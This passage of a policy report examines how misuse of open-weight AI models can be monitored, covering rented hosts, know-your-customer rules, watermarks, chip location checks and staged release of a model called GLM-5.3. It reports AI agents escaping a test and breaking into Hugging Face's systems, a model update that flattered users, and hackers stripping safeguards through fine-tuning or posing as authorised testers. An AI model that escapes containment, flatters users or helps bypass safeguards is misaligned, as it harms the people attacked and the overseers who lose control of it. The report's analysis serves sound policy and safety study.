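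Or she could rent a machine by the hour and download and install the weights herself. Her prompts then travel over an encrypted connection to the machine, where her own software decrypts them. The host sees her payment details, the hardware she chose, how long it ran, and how much data went to which addresses, but it normally doesn't see the prompts.

GLM-5.3 has the same weights in both cases, so it can explain a flaw in a mail server equally well. Different parties can see the user's question in each case.

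Renting a machine also gives her more control over the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with access to a model can easily disable filters that run alongside it. They add that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The renter can install any of these versions, even if inference services decline to offer them.

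A host can sometimes see inside the machines it rents out. Most are virtual machines, which are sealed-off shares of a larger computer, and the software that divides up the computer can in principle read their memory. Google sells this as a security feature. If a customer turns it on, Google scans the memory of her virtual machines from outside for malicious software. Amazon, by contrast, designed its current machines so that its staff cannot log in to them or read their memory. On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, the machine may belong to a small firm or a private individual, and the renter has much less reason to be confident that nobody will look.

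### What the hosts promise

Amazon runs open-weight models for customers through its Bedrock service and also rents out machines on which customers can install the models themselves. In 2025, Amazon's documentation described automated checks for abuse on Bedrock, with no human review of prompts or answers. A customer who installed the same model on a rented machine would avoid those checks, but Amazon's acceptable use policy would still apply. The policy forbids illegal activity and attacks on other people's systems, and it lets Amazon investigate, cut off access and report suspected crimes.

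Google's cloud terms contain similar bans and also forbid customers from mining cryptocurrency without permission. Google can enforce the mining rule without reading anyone's files because mining keeps processors busy in a recognisable way. It normally notifies customers who break the rules and gives them 24 hours to fix the problem before suspending the service, though it can act immediately in an emergency. This procedure is better than the one Google used when it closed the San Francisco father's personal account.

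Smaller inference services have competed partly on privacy. In 2025 Fireworks AI promised not to log prompts or answers for open models unless the customer agreed. It still kept metadata such as the length of each request, and one optional feature stored conversations for 30 days by default. DeepInfra also generally logged only metadata, but reserved the right to look at and log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. Under either policy, as with zero data retention, the host usually couldn't study the consultant's twenty questions together because it wouldn't have kept them.

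The host of a rented machine depends largely on outsiders to learn of possible misuse. If the consultant's machine starts probing a mail server, the server's owner can look up the machine's internet address and complain to the host. The host can then ask her for an explanation, and she can show her client's contract. But if she only asks GLM-5.3 for advice and does the work from somewhere else, nobody has reason to complain to the host. Microsoft similarly relied on outside reporting and its own business records when it investigated Unit 8200.

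### What the developer can learn

Z.AI has little right to find out about misuse on other companies' machines. It released earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice. A host that discovers a criminal using such a model doesn't have to tell the developer. Meta's licence for its Llama models is stricter. It prohibits certain uses, and Meta invites people to report violations, but the licence doesn't require hosts to monitor their customers. Amazon has also promised that developers whose models run on Bedrock can't see customers' prompts.

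A developer could write a reporting duty into its licence. Large hosts would probably comply, but the people most likely to misuse a model would not. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version.

They suggest that developers use indirect evidence instead, such as abuse of similar hosted models, checks on publicly shared modified versions, and warnings from other companies. For example, Z.AI might notice a new trick on its own API and reasonably assume it also works on copies elsewhere. It could then publish a fix, but each host would have to choose to install it.

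For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move from developers to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that run them. This makes sense for inference services, which can observe how the models are used. A company that rents out bare machines can realistically only check the customer.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed similar checks for cloud companies. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack someone, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who they are, which can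 leave police unable to identify them. A banned chatbot user who opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, presents the same problem.

The proposal would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to make foreign resellers do the same. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access accounts. Although the rule was aimed at foreigners, companies would have needed some information from every customer to determine who was foreign.

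The proposal would also have required companies to identify any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to disclose the training run. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted accounts for particular people, or for people in countries where abuse was common. A company with a good programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

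Industry groups objected to almost every part of the proposed rule. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which several technology associations signed, argued that cloud companies don't readily have information about how their customers train AI. Cloud companies had an interest in saying so, but this is true of rented machines, and a reporting duty would have pushed hosts to look more closely at what their customers were doing. The law firm Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, noted that the rule defined cloud services broadly enough to include companies that translate website names into internet addresses, and that breaking it could bring criminal penalties.

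Others doubted that the checks would work. SIIA, a software industry association, warned that criminals would evade them while small and medium-sized businesses paid the costs. A hacker who already uses stolen credit cards can probably get a stolen passport scan. But getting each new identity takes time or money, and the checks were mainly meant to make it harder for attackers to keep replacing servers. Checks that only slow attackers down could still be worth having if they cost everyone else little, though the critics expected them to be expensive.

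The privacy objection is stronger. GNI, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and investors, argued that the rule would create large stores of personal data that governments would demand and hackers would try to steal. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the documents to prove their age.

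The think tank IST (2024) preferred the exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes, provided that the government specified what a programme must contain and gave companies due process before revoking an exemption. The exemption would shift attention from customers' identities to how hosts handle abuse, such as how quickly they answer complaints. It wouldn't help police identify an attacker who had already left the host.

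The government never finished the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021. In the spring of 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the comments it had received by April 2024.

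### Remote access to AI chips

The United States has since returned to customer checks, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips they aren't allowed to buy. For years its export rules didn't prevent this. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that providing computing capacity over the internet wasn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

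BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made customer checks a condition for some chip sales to China and Macau. It requires recipients to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires an export licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, and that data centres already serving such customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves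 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including who owns them directly or indirectly.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units. A customer would need about 760 H100s to reach the threshold. A machine with eight, enough to run many large open-weight models, provides about 1% of the threshold.

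The rule thus does little about ordinary misuse. It would affect a Chinese company that rented thousands of chips for cancer research, but not a criminal of any nationality who rented eight to plan a break-in.

Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two members of Congress introduced it in June, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The law would need to define misuse clearly, because a host that can't read prompts may have only a customer's nationality and electricity consumption to judge by.

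European rules have focused more on whoever supplies the model. Tse and colleagues explain that under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies an open-weight model enough to significantly change its capabilities or risks can become its legal "provider", with duties of its own. Renting out the server on which someone else modifies the model doesn't count as modifying it.

### What metadata can show

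Metadata is most useful for finding very large training runs. The time a run takes is roughly

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *F* × *u*)

where *C* is the number of calculations, *N* the number of chips, *F* each chip's top speed and *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations. With 30,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed, that would take a little over three months. A host could hardly miss a customer who kept 30,000 chips busy for that long.

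A cloud provider that sees a customer using thousands of chips around the clock might misunderstand what the customer is doing. The customer could be training a model, but could also be running a popular chatbot or simulating new drugs. Network traffic can help distinguish these uses, because a training run sends huge amounts of data between chips and little to the outside world, while a chatbot exchanges messages with many users and is usually busier in the daytime. These patterns might justify asking a customer what they are training, but they don't reveal what the model will be used for.

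The consultant's use is far too small to notice. A model performs about two calculations per token (a word or piece of a word) for every weight it uses. If the model uses 40 billion weights per token and her twenty exchanges average 2,000 tokens each, the total is about 3 × 10^15 calculations, or one thirty-billionth of the reporting threshold. On a rented machine, that might appear as a few minutes of activity over two weeks. A student who asked for help with twenty essays would produce a similar record.

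Some harmful training is hard to notice too. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so a customer could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. A compute threshold low enough to flag that customer would also flag a great many researchers and small businesses.

### Checking identity instead of reading prompts

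Providers of hosted models also use identity checks. OpenAI vets security professionals, and since 2025 it has required some API customers to provide a government identity document before using certain models. Casper and colleagues list identity checks, misuse monitoring and enforcement of usage rules among the tools a developer has while it controls the API.

An identity check would usually intrude on the consultant less than reading her prompts would. Her bank and employer already know her name, but her prompts may reveal how to break into her client's mail server. Checking her credentials could also be more informative, because it might establish that she works for a registered security firm, which her twenty questions wouldn't show. However, the check wouldn't reveal what she did afterwards, and a dishonest employee of a respectable firm would pass it. Identity checks are therefore a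 reasonable substitute for monitoring when deciding whom to trust with a powerful tool, but a poor one for detecting abuse of that trust.

How intrusive the check is also depends on what records the host keeps. A host that stores a passport scan with two years of login times and internet addresses has a fairly detailed account of where and when she has worked. An outside company could verify the document and tell the host only that the customer passed, leaving the host with no scan for hackers to steal. Police with a warrant could still go to the verifier if an attack came from her machine.

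Identity checks mostly exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some lack an accepted document or a bank card, and others live in a country the provider doesn't serve. An Iranian activist who wants help checking her phone for government spyware may have both problems, and she also has good reason not to give her name. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks even for ordinary customers of American clouds. Content monitoring would at least let her use the service, though it would expose what she asked.

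A sensible rule would require proof of identity only where the stakes are high, such as for very large amounts of computing power or hosted models with unusually dangerous abilities. People renting a few chips, like the consultant with her eight-chip machine, would need only ordinary payment details. A stricter rule would inconvenience her more than a determined attacker, who could rent from a host in another country or run a smaller model on his own computer.

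## Open-weight models on the user's own hardware

A customer who doesn't want any host to handle her prompts can run an open-weight model on her own machine. For GLM-5.3, that machine has to be powerful. The model has 753 billion weights, and the memory they need, in gigabytes, is roughly

billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

At 16 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. Many people therefore quantize large models, which means storing each weight less precisely. At four bits, GLM-5.3 needs about 380 gigabytes, so it fits on some very expensive desktop computers but runs slowly. Smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

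If the security consultant sets this up, she can ask her twenty questions about software flaws with her internet connection switched off.

### What the developer loses

The developer can't see how people use a model on their own hardware. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI adapts an earlier one for AI models in general, which relied on identity checks, API filters and oversight of where customers deploy a model. Tse and colleagues explain that all three depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

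The developer can't suspend users either. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first ChatGPT account, but someone running GLM-5.3 on their own computer has no account that the developer could ban.

The developer also can't recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone install it.

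People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards built into a model.

A hosted provider that promises not to keep or read customers' data also sees less of how they use its model. Unlike the developer of a local model, though, it can still filter requests or cut off a customer.

### How far open-weight models trail

The loss of monitoring matters more if the models people can download are nearly as capable as the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon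 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months.

Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. GLM-5.3 has the highest score of any open-weight model on a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind the best hosted models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight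 models through most of 2025.

In one of AISI's tests, a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model less than seven months older. The network had no defenders watching it, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. But the attempts were cheap, at about $85 for a full run with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

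A fair estimate for December 2026 is therefore that open-weight models trail the best hosted models by about three months in general ability and about half a year in hacking. AISI treats the hacking gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without the same safeguards.

### What outsiders can still learn

Several people and organisations can still learn something about local use, though most of them learn very little.

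| Source of information | What it shows | Who runs it | Can the user avoid it? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download registration | Who downloaded a copy | The developer or download site | Yes, by getting a copy elsewhere | It lists mostly innocent people |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Which model produced a text or picture, or which model a copy came from | The developer | Often | Users may not know about them |
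| Tracking on public platforms | Published versions and download counts | The platform | Yes, by not publishing | Little, because the material is public |
| Misuse of hosted models | Methods that might also work locally | Providers | Yes; it never covers local use | Providers study their customers to learn about other people |
| Monitoring of work computers | Potentially everything on the machine | The employer | Not on that computer | Notice and proportion |
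| Search under a warrant | Files still on the device | The police | Partly, for example with encryption | The device holds much else |
| Chip location checks | Where a chip is | The manufacturer, seller or government | It depends on the design | Later versions might report more |
| Checks at the point of harm | An order, a payment or a break-in | The business or person at risk | Only if some businesses don't check | Mistaken refusals |

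### Registration

Many developers ask for contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before letting someone download a model. This does well on notice and consent. But in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study of the law on sexual abuse images, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out that it can only record who obtained the model and can't enforce anything afterwards.

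A developer's download records don't reliably show who has a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the first version of its Llama model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

A complete list wouldn't reveal much either. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, reports 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*. Some of those are repeat downloads by the same people or automated systems. If an attacker used GLM-5.3, finding the consultant's name on such a long list would tell the police almost nothing about her. A licence has a related weakness, because a developer can sue over a breach only after finding out about it.

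### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden signal in what a model produces. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model picks each new word. It does this with a secret key and the word before, and it gives the green words a small advantage. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test is

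*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

where *T* is the number of words and *G* the number of green ones. Ordinary text reaches a *z* of 4 by chance about once in 32,000 times. A 200-word answer needs 129 green words to get there, while a 20-word answer needs 19, so the test works poorly on short texts. It also makes some mistakes at scale. Among a million texts written by people, it would attribute about 30 to the model.

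A provider can add this kind of watermark on its own servers, but on her own computer the consultant can choose word-picking software that doesn't add one. Developers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such watermarks became undetectable after common changes to a model, including quantization. Someone who quantizes GLM-5.3 to fit it on a desktop computer could therefore erase a watermark without knowing it was there.

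Research on whether watermarks survive further training is mixed, according to Mai and colleagues. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them. A watermark is therefore useful evidence of where a picture probably came from, but it shouldn't be the only basis for finding someone guilty of misuse.

A fingerprint identifies the model rather than its output. The developer can train a model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase. If the developer suspects that a company is selling access to an unlicensed copy, it can enter the phrase and check for that answer. In tests of one such method on 11 language models, the fingerprint survived some common kinds of further training. But the developer has to be able to send the model a prompt, which it can't do if the model runs only on the consultant's computer.

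Researchers can also compare two sets of weights statistically to see whether one model descends from the other. Comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4.5 million for 3,000 models. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods also have trouble with models made by merging several others.

These marks intrude very little on users as long as they identify only a model. Printer dots are more intrusive because they identify a particular machine. A developer could make model marks nearly as intrusive by giving each registered user a differently marked copy. Anything users published from their copies could then be traced to them, so they would need clear notice before downloading. The marks are also useless until somebody else sees the output, and the consultant has no reason to publish the answers to her twenty questions.

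### Modified copies on public platforms

People often share their modified versions of a model on public sites, where anyone can examine them. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found about 35,000 add-on files on such sites that could produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A platform that finds such a file can remove it.

Checking uploaded files is the easiest to justify of the methods that try to find misuse before a crime, because the uploaders chose to make the files public. It needs no access to private conversations, and a platform can let an uploader contest a removal.

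Monitoring public model repositories still misses most local use. When GLM-5.3 had 410,074 monthly downloads, its page listed only three versions with further training and 37 quantized ones. Mai and colleagues warn that uploaders often write their own file descriptions and can easily lie in them, and that files disappear from public view when people move them to private forums or messaging channels. Casper and colleagues add that Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break its rules.

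### Clues from hosted models

Providers' reports about their own customers offer hints about what people do with local models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 organisations while claiming to do authorised security testing. Other companies can learn from the report which stages of an attack AI now handles well, and those stages are probably similar for attackers using local models.

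But these reports cover only hackers who chose a hosted model. If careful attackers move to local models first, the reports will increasingly describe the careless ones. A fall in misuse on hosted models could then mean either that attackers had given up or that they had switched to local models. And a provider can't justify keeping its customers' prompts for longer just because they might help it guess how strangers use models on their own hardware.

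### Work computers

An employer that owns the consultant's laptop can see far more than the model's developer. Its management software can list the programs on the machine and detect a 380-gigabyte file. Some products also take screenshots or record keystrokes, which would capture her prompts even when the model runs offline. The employer could instead run GLM-5.3 on a company server and keep logs there, which would make the employer the host.

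European law limits this monitoring even though the employer owns everything. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company recorded private messages that an engineer sent his brother and fiancée from an account he had opened for work. Although the company had banned personal use of its computers, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't determined whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went. In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined a property company €40,000 for software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and measured how long they went without typing or moving the mouse.

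A sensible employer could choose which models to allow on work machines and examine prompts only after a specific complaint. It could check the consultant's questions against her client's contract, as could a business that reviews its own alerts from a hosted model. But a criminal group won't report itself, and many people who use local models have no employer or use their own computers.

### A seized computer

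Police who obtain the computer can examine it for traces of how a local model was used. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone's contents even after arresting its owner, and the same reasoning covers a laptop. They might find the weights and a saved history of conversations, or they might find nothing, because many programs let users turn the history off. If the disk is encrypted, they may not be able to read it, and American courts disagree about when police can force a suspect to give up a password.

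A watermark can help at this stage. Mai and colleagues give the example of an illegal picture on a suspect's device. If its watermark identifies the model that produced it, and that model is also on the device, police have some reason to think the suspect made the picture rather than downloaded it. In England and Wales the model itself may also be evidence, because the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess a program designed to produce child sexual abuse images.

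A search under a warrant meets the tests of legitimacy better than any other way of reading someone's prompts. A judge has authorised it, the police must state what they are looking for, and the suspect can challenge the evidence in court. But it exposes a lot of unrelated private material. It also starts only after the police suspect someone, so it can help punish a break-in but will rarely reveal one that nobody has noticed.

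### Chips that report their location

A chip could itself report something about its use. American politicians have mostly considered having chips report their location, because they want to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence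 bill, whose final text negotiators expected to publish in December.

Location checks by signal rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × round trip in milliseconds

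If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow response proves much less, because the chip might be far away or have a poor connection. The check also works only if the chip's key stays secret, since a smuggler who extracted the key could respond from another machine.

In December 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, announced optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, including where they are. That summer, after Chinese officials questioned it about possible backdoors, the company had said that its chips had no "kill switches" and shouldn't have them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia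 representatives privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is believable because Nvidia already offers software that reports location, but a check that smugglers can't defeat is harder to build than software that customers install by choice.

Rehman, a blogger with no legal experience, makes a good practical objection to using inspections instead. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and a data centre operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand.

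A location check can pass the tests of legitimacy if the government tells buyers about it and uses it only to find smuggled chips. It reveals much less than a log of prompts, and most of the affected chips are in data centres, not people's homes. But because it reveals so little, it does almost nothing about misuse. The House committee's version covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to a computer that the consultant bought and uses in the United States. Even if it did, the check would show only that her computer was at her office.

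A chip could in principle report which model it was running, or block unauthorised ones. Tse and colleagues mention early research on models that run only after an authorised decryption step, but nobody has demonstrated this with a model as large as GLM-5.3. A chip that examined prompts would be another form of on-device scanning, with the same risk that governments would later expand what it looked for.

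### Checks at the point of harm

A person can plan a crime entirely on her own computer, but to carry it out she usually has to do something beyond it, such as order materials, move money or connect to someone else's machine. The supplier, the bank or the machine's owner can check that activity without knowing whether she used GLM-5.3, ChatGPT or a library book.

Tse and colleagues give the example of compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, and can confirm that the customer is a real researcher. Many suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a customer can look for one that doesn't. The software also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed some AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After an update, it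 caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

Banks can do something similar with payments. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. The bank could not know how the fraudsters had made the video, but the transfers gave it a chance to stop the fraud. Since October 2024, British banks that reasonably suspect fraud have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours while they contact the customer. The delay is annoying for someone buying a house, but the customer knows about it and can explain the payment.

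The consultant's case shows the main advantage of these checks. If she probes a mail server, whether her client's or a stranger's, the owner's security staff may see it in their logs, and they know whether they hired her. None of the AI companies had that information when they looked at her twenty questions.

False alarms are less of a problem here as well. Most people who ask how to crash a mail server are programmers or students, but a large share of those who try to crash one without permission mean harm. The owner is also monitoring his own machine for his own protection. He has to respect the privacy of the people whose email he stores, but an attacker can't reasonably object to him logging attacks.

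This check has the disadvantage of coming late. A hosted model can refuse to help on the first day of planning, whereas a server's owner may notice the attack only when it begins, or months afterwards. Potential victims also have to pay for the monitoring. A large bank can watch its network around the clock, but a small clinic with an old mail server probably can't. If local models make attacks cheaper, governments and software companies will have to help such organisations more than they do now.

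For some harms, there is no good place to put a check. Someone who makes sexual abuse images at home doesn't have to order anything, and may never share them. Mai and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, which found 26,385% more AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The percentage is so large partly because the foundation had found only 13 in 2024, but the 2025 total was still more than 3,400. Mai and colleagues also cite a report that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people receive over 40 million visitors a month. Those sites rely on hosts and payment companies, so authorities can still act against much of this abuse even if the underlying models are open.

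Shootings are another difficult case. If someone discusses one with a local model, no provider can notice, and the police have to rely on reports from relatives, schools or gun sellers.

### Decisions before release

A developer that can't monitor or recall a model has to judge how dangerous it is before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model, should release a yellow one in stages or to limited groups, and should hold back a red one. They recommend judging a model by the most dangerous version a well-funded group could make from it, because users can modify what they download. They also recommend comparing it with what is already available, since a model adds little risk if cheap existing tools can do the same things.

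GLM-5.3 is the best example of a staged release so far. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while its security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.AI's tests, the model was slightly better than the leading American models at finding known software flaws but worse at exploiting them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 78% for Claude Mythos 5 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

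The delay had some value because Z.AI could still watch how its partners used the model and add safeguards. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI also listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. The list gave the projects' maintainers a chance to repair the flaws. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

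But a two-week delay is short. Many organisations take longer than that to install a patch, and if GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best hosted models, the delay gave defenders only about 7% more time to prepare. Z.AI acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release. It also decided for itself when the model was ready. Tse and colleagues cite the release as a good example of staging, but three of them work for Z.AI and the others work with it, so their view isn't independent.

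Even this much caution is unusual. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. For six of the models, it described some effort to choose training data with safety in mind. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of deliberately altered versions before release, and none mentioned a staged release. Some developers may have taken precautions they didn't document, but outsiders can't tell.

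Filtering the training data is the most durable precaution available. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training text, the model never acquires much of that knowledge, so a user has less to recover later. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Models trained on the filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a model without the knowledge could still answer dangerous questions if a user gave it a textbook. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering did little for gpt-oss, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details.

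Filtering is less promising for hacking, because the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. It also wouldn't have solved the problem with GLM-5.3, which uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and gained its new abilities from later training on practical tasks. On its model page, Z.AI describes the model's cyber skill as "emergent" and says that it grew "faster than we expected". That is only partly convincing, since the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. It was surprised by how much the model also improved at exploiting them. A developer could test for dangerous skills throughout training and stop when they appear, but this is harder when the same skills make the model a better programmer.

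### Whether to accept the loss

Many people choose local models because nobody can monitor them. In *AI Goes Off the Grid*, Sokhansanj (2025) points out that lawyers worry about exposing clients' secrets or losing legal privilege when a provider logs their prompts. Hospitals have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. He also mentions political activists, who may fear a government more than a company. The Iranian activist who couldn't safely give a hosted service her name could run a small model on her own computer and ask it how to check her phone for spyware.

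People also run models on their own hardware to avoid depending on a provider. AISI notes that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without any signal. He writes that the people behind such projects could not have rented what they built.

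Security work is an especially good example. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards kept leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The consultant would run into the same problem, because an investigator has to ask about attacks. Z.AI made a similar argument for publishing GLM-5.3, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".

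On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and its own hosted models had just caused a serious breach. But AISI, which has no product to sell, reaches a similar conclusion about very capable models. It calls the risk from releasing them "persistent and irreversible", since nobody can add monitoring to the copies later.

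Some evidence suggests the danger is smaller than Brockman fears. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of success, on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. The best proprietary models, without their safeguards, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But GLM-5.3, released only weeks later, scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same test, and open-weight models now trail hosted ones by only months.

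The arguments for private use are strongest for the models that most people can run at home, which are further behind the best models than the largest open-weight models are. A law that forced the consultant's laptop to report her questions would expose her client's secrets and still miss anyone who used an older copy. The arguments against release are strongest for a new model that makes a serious harm much easier, particularly a harm that no bank, laboratory supplier or server owner can stop. At present the developer alone decides whether a model poses that kind of risk, although it gains customers and reputation by releasing the model, and strangers suffer most of the harm if it misjudges the risk.

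## Proposals to set the line in law

Companies now make most of the decisions about monitoring AI misuse, from OpenAI's threshold for calling the police to Z.AI's choice of when to publish a model's weights. Legislators and legal scholars want the law to settle more of these decisions. Some would require providers to report misuse, keep records or warn the police. Others would make AI conversations confidential, or protect people's freedom to run software on their own machines.

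### Reporting what a provider finds

American law requires providers to report the child sexual abuse images they find but doesn't require them to search for them. In March 2025, de Mello Barreto discussed a similar rule for dangerous uses of AI in a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. A provider that caught a user trying to design a virus would have to report the attempt to a central body, which could alert other developers. This would help with a weakness of private monitoring, since a user banned by one company can move to another. The reports would also include failed attempts, which rarely reach the news.

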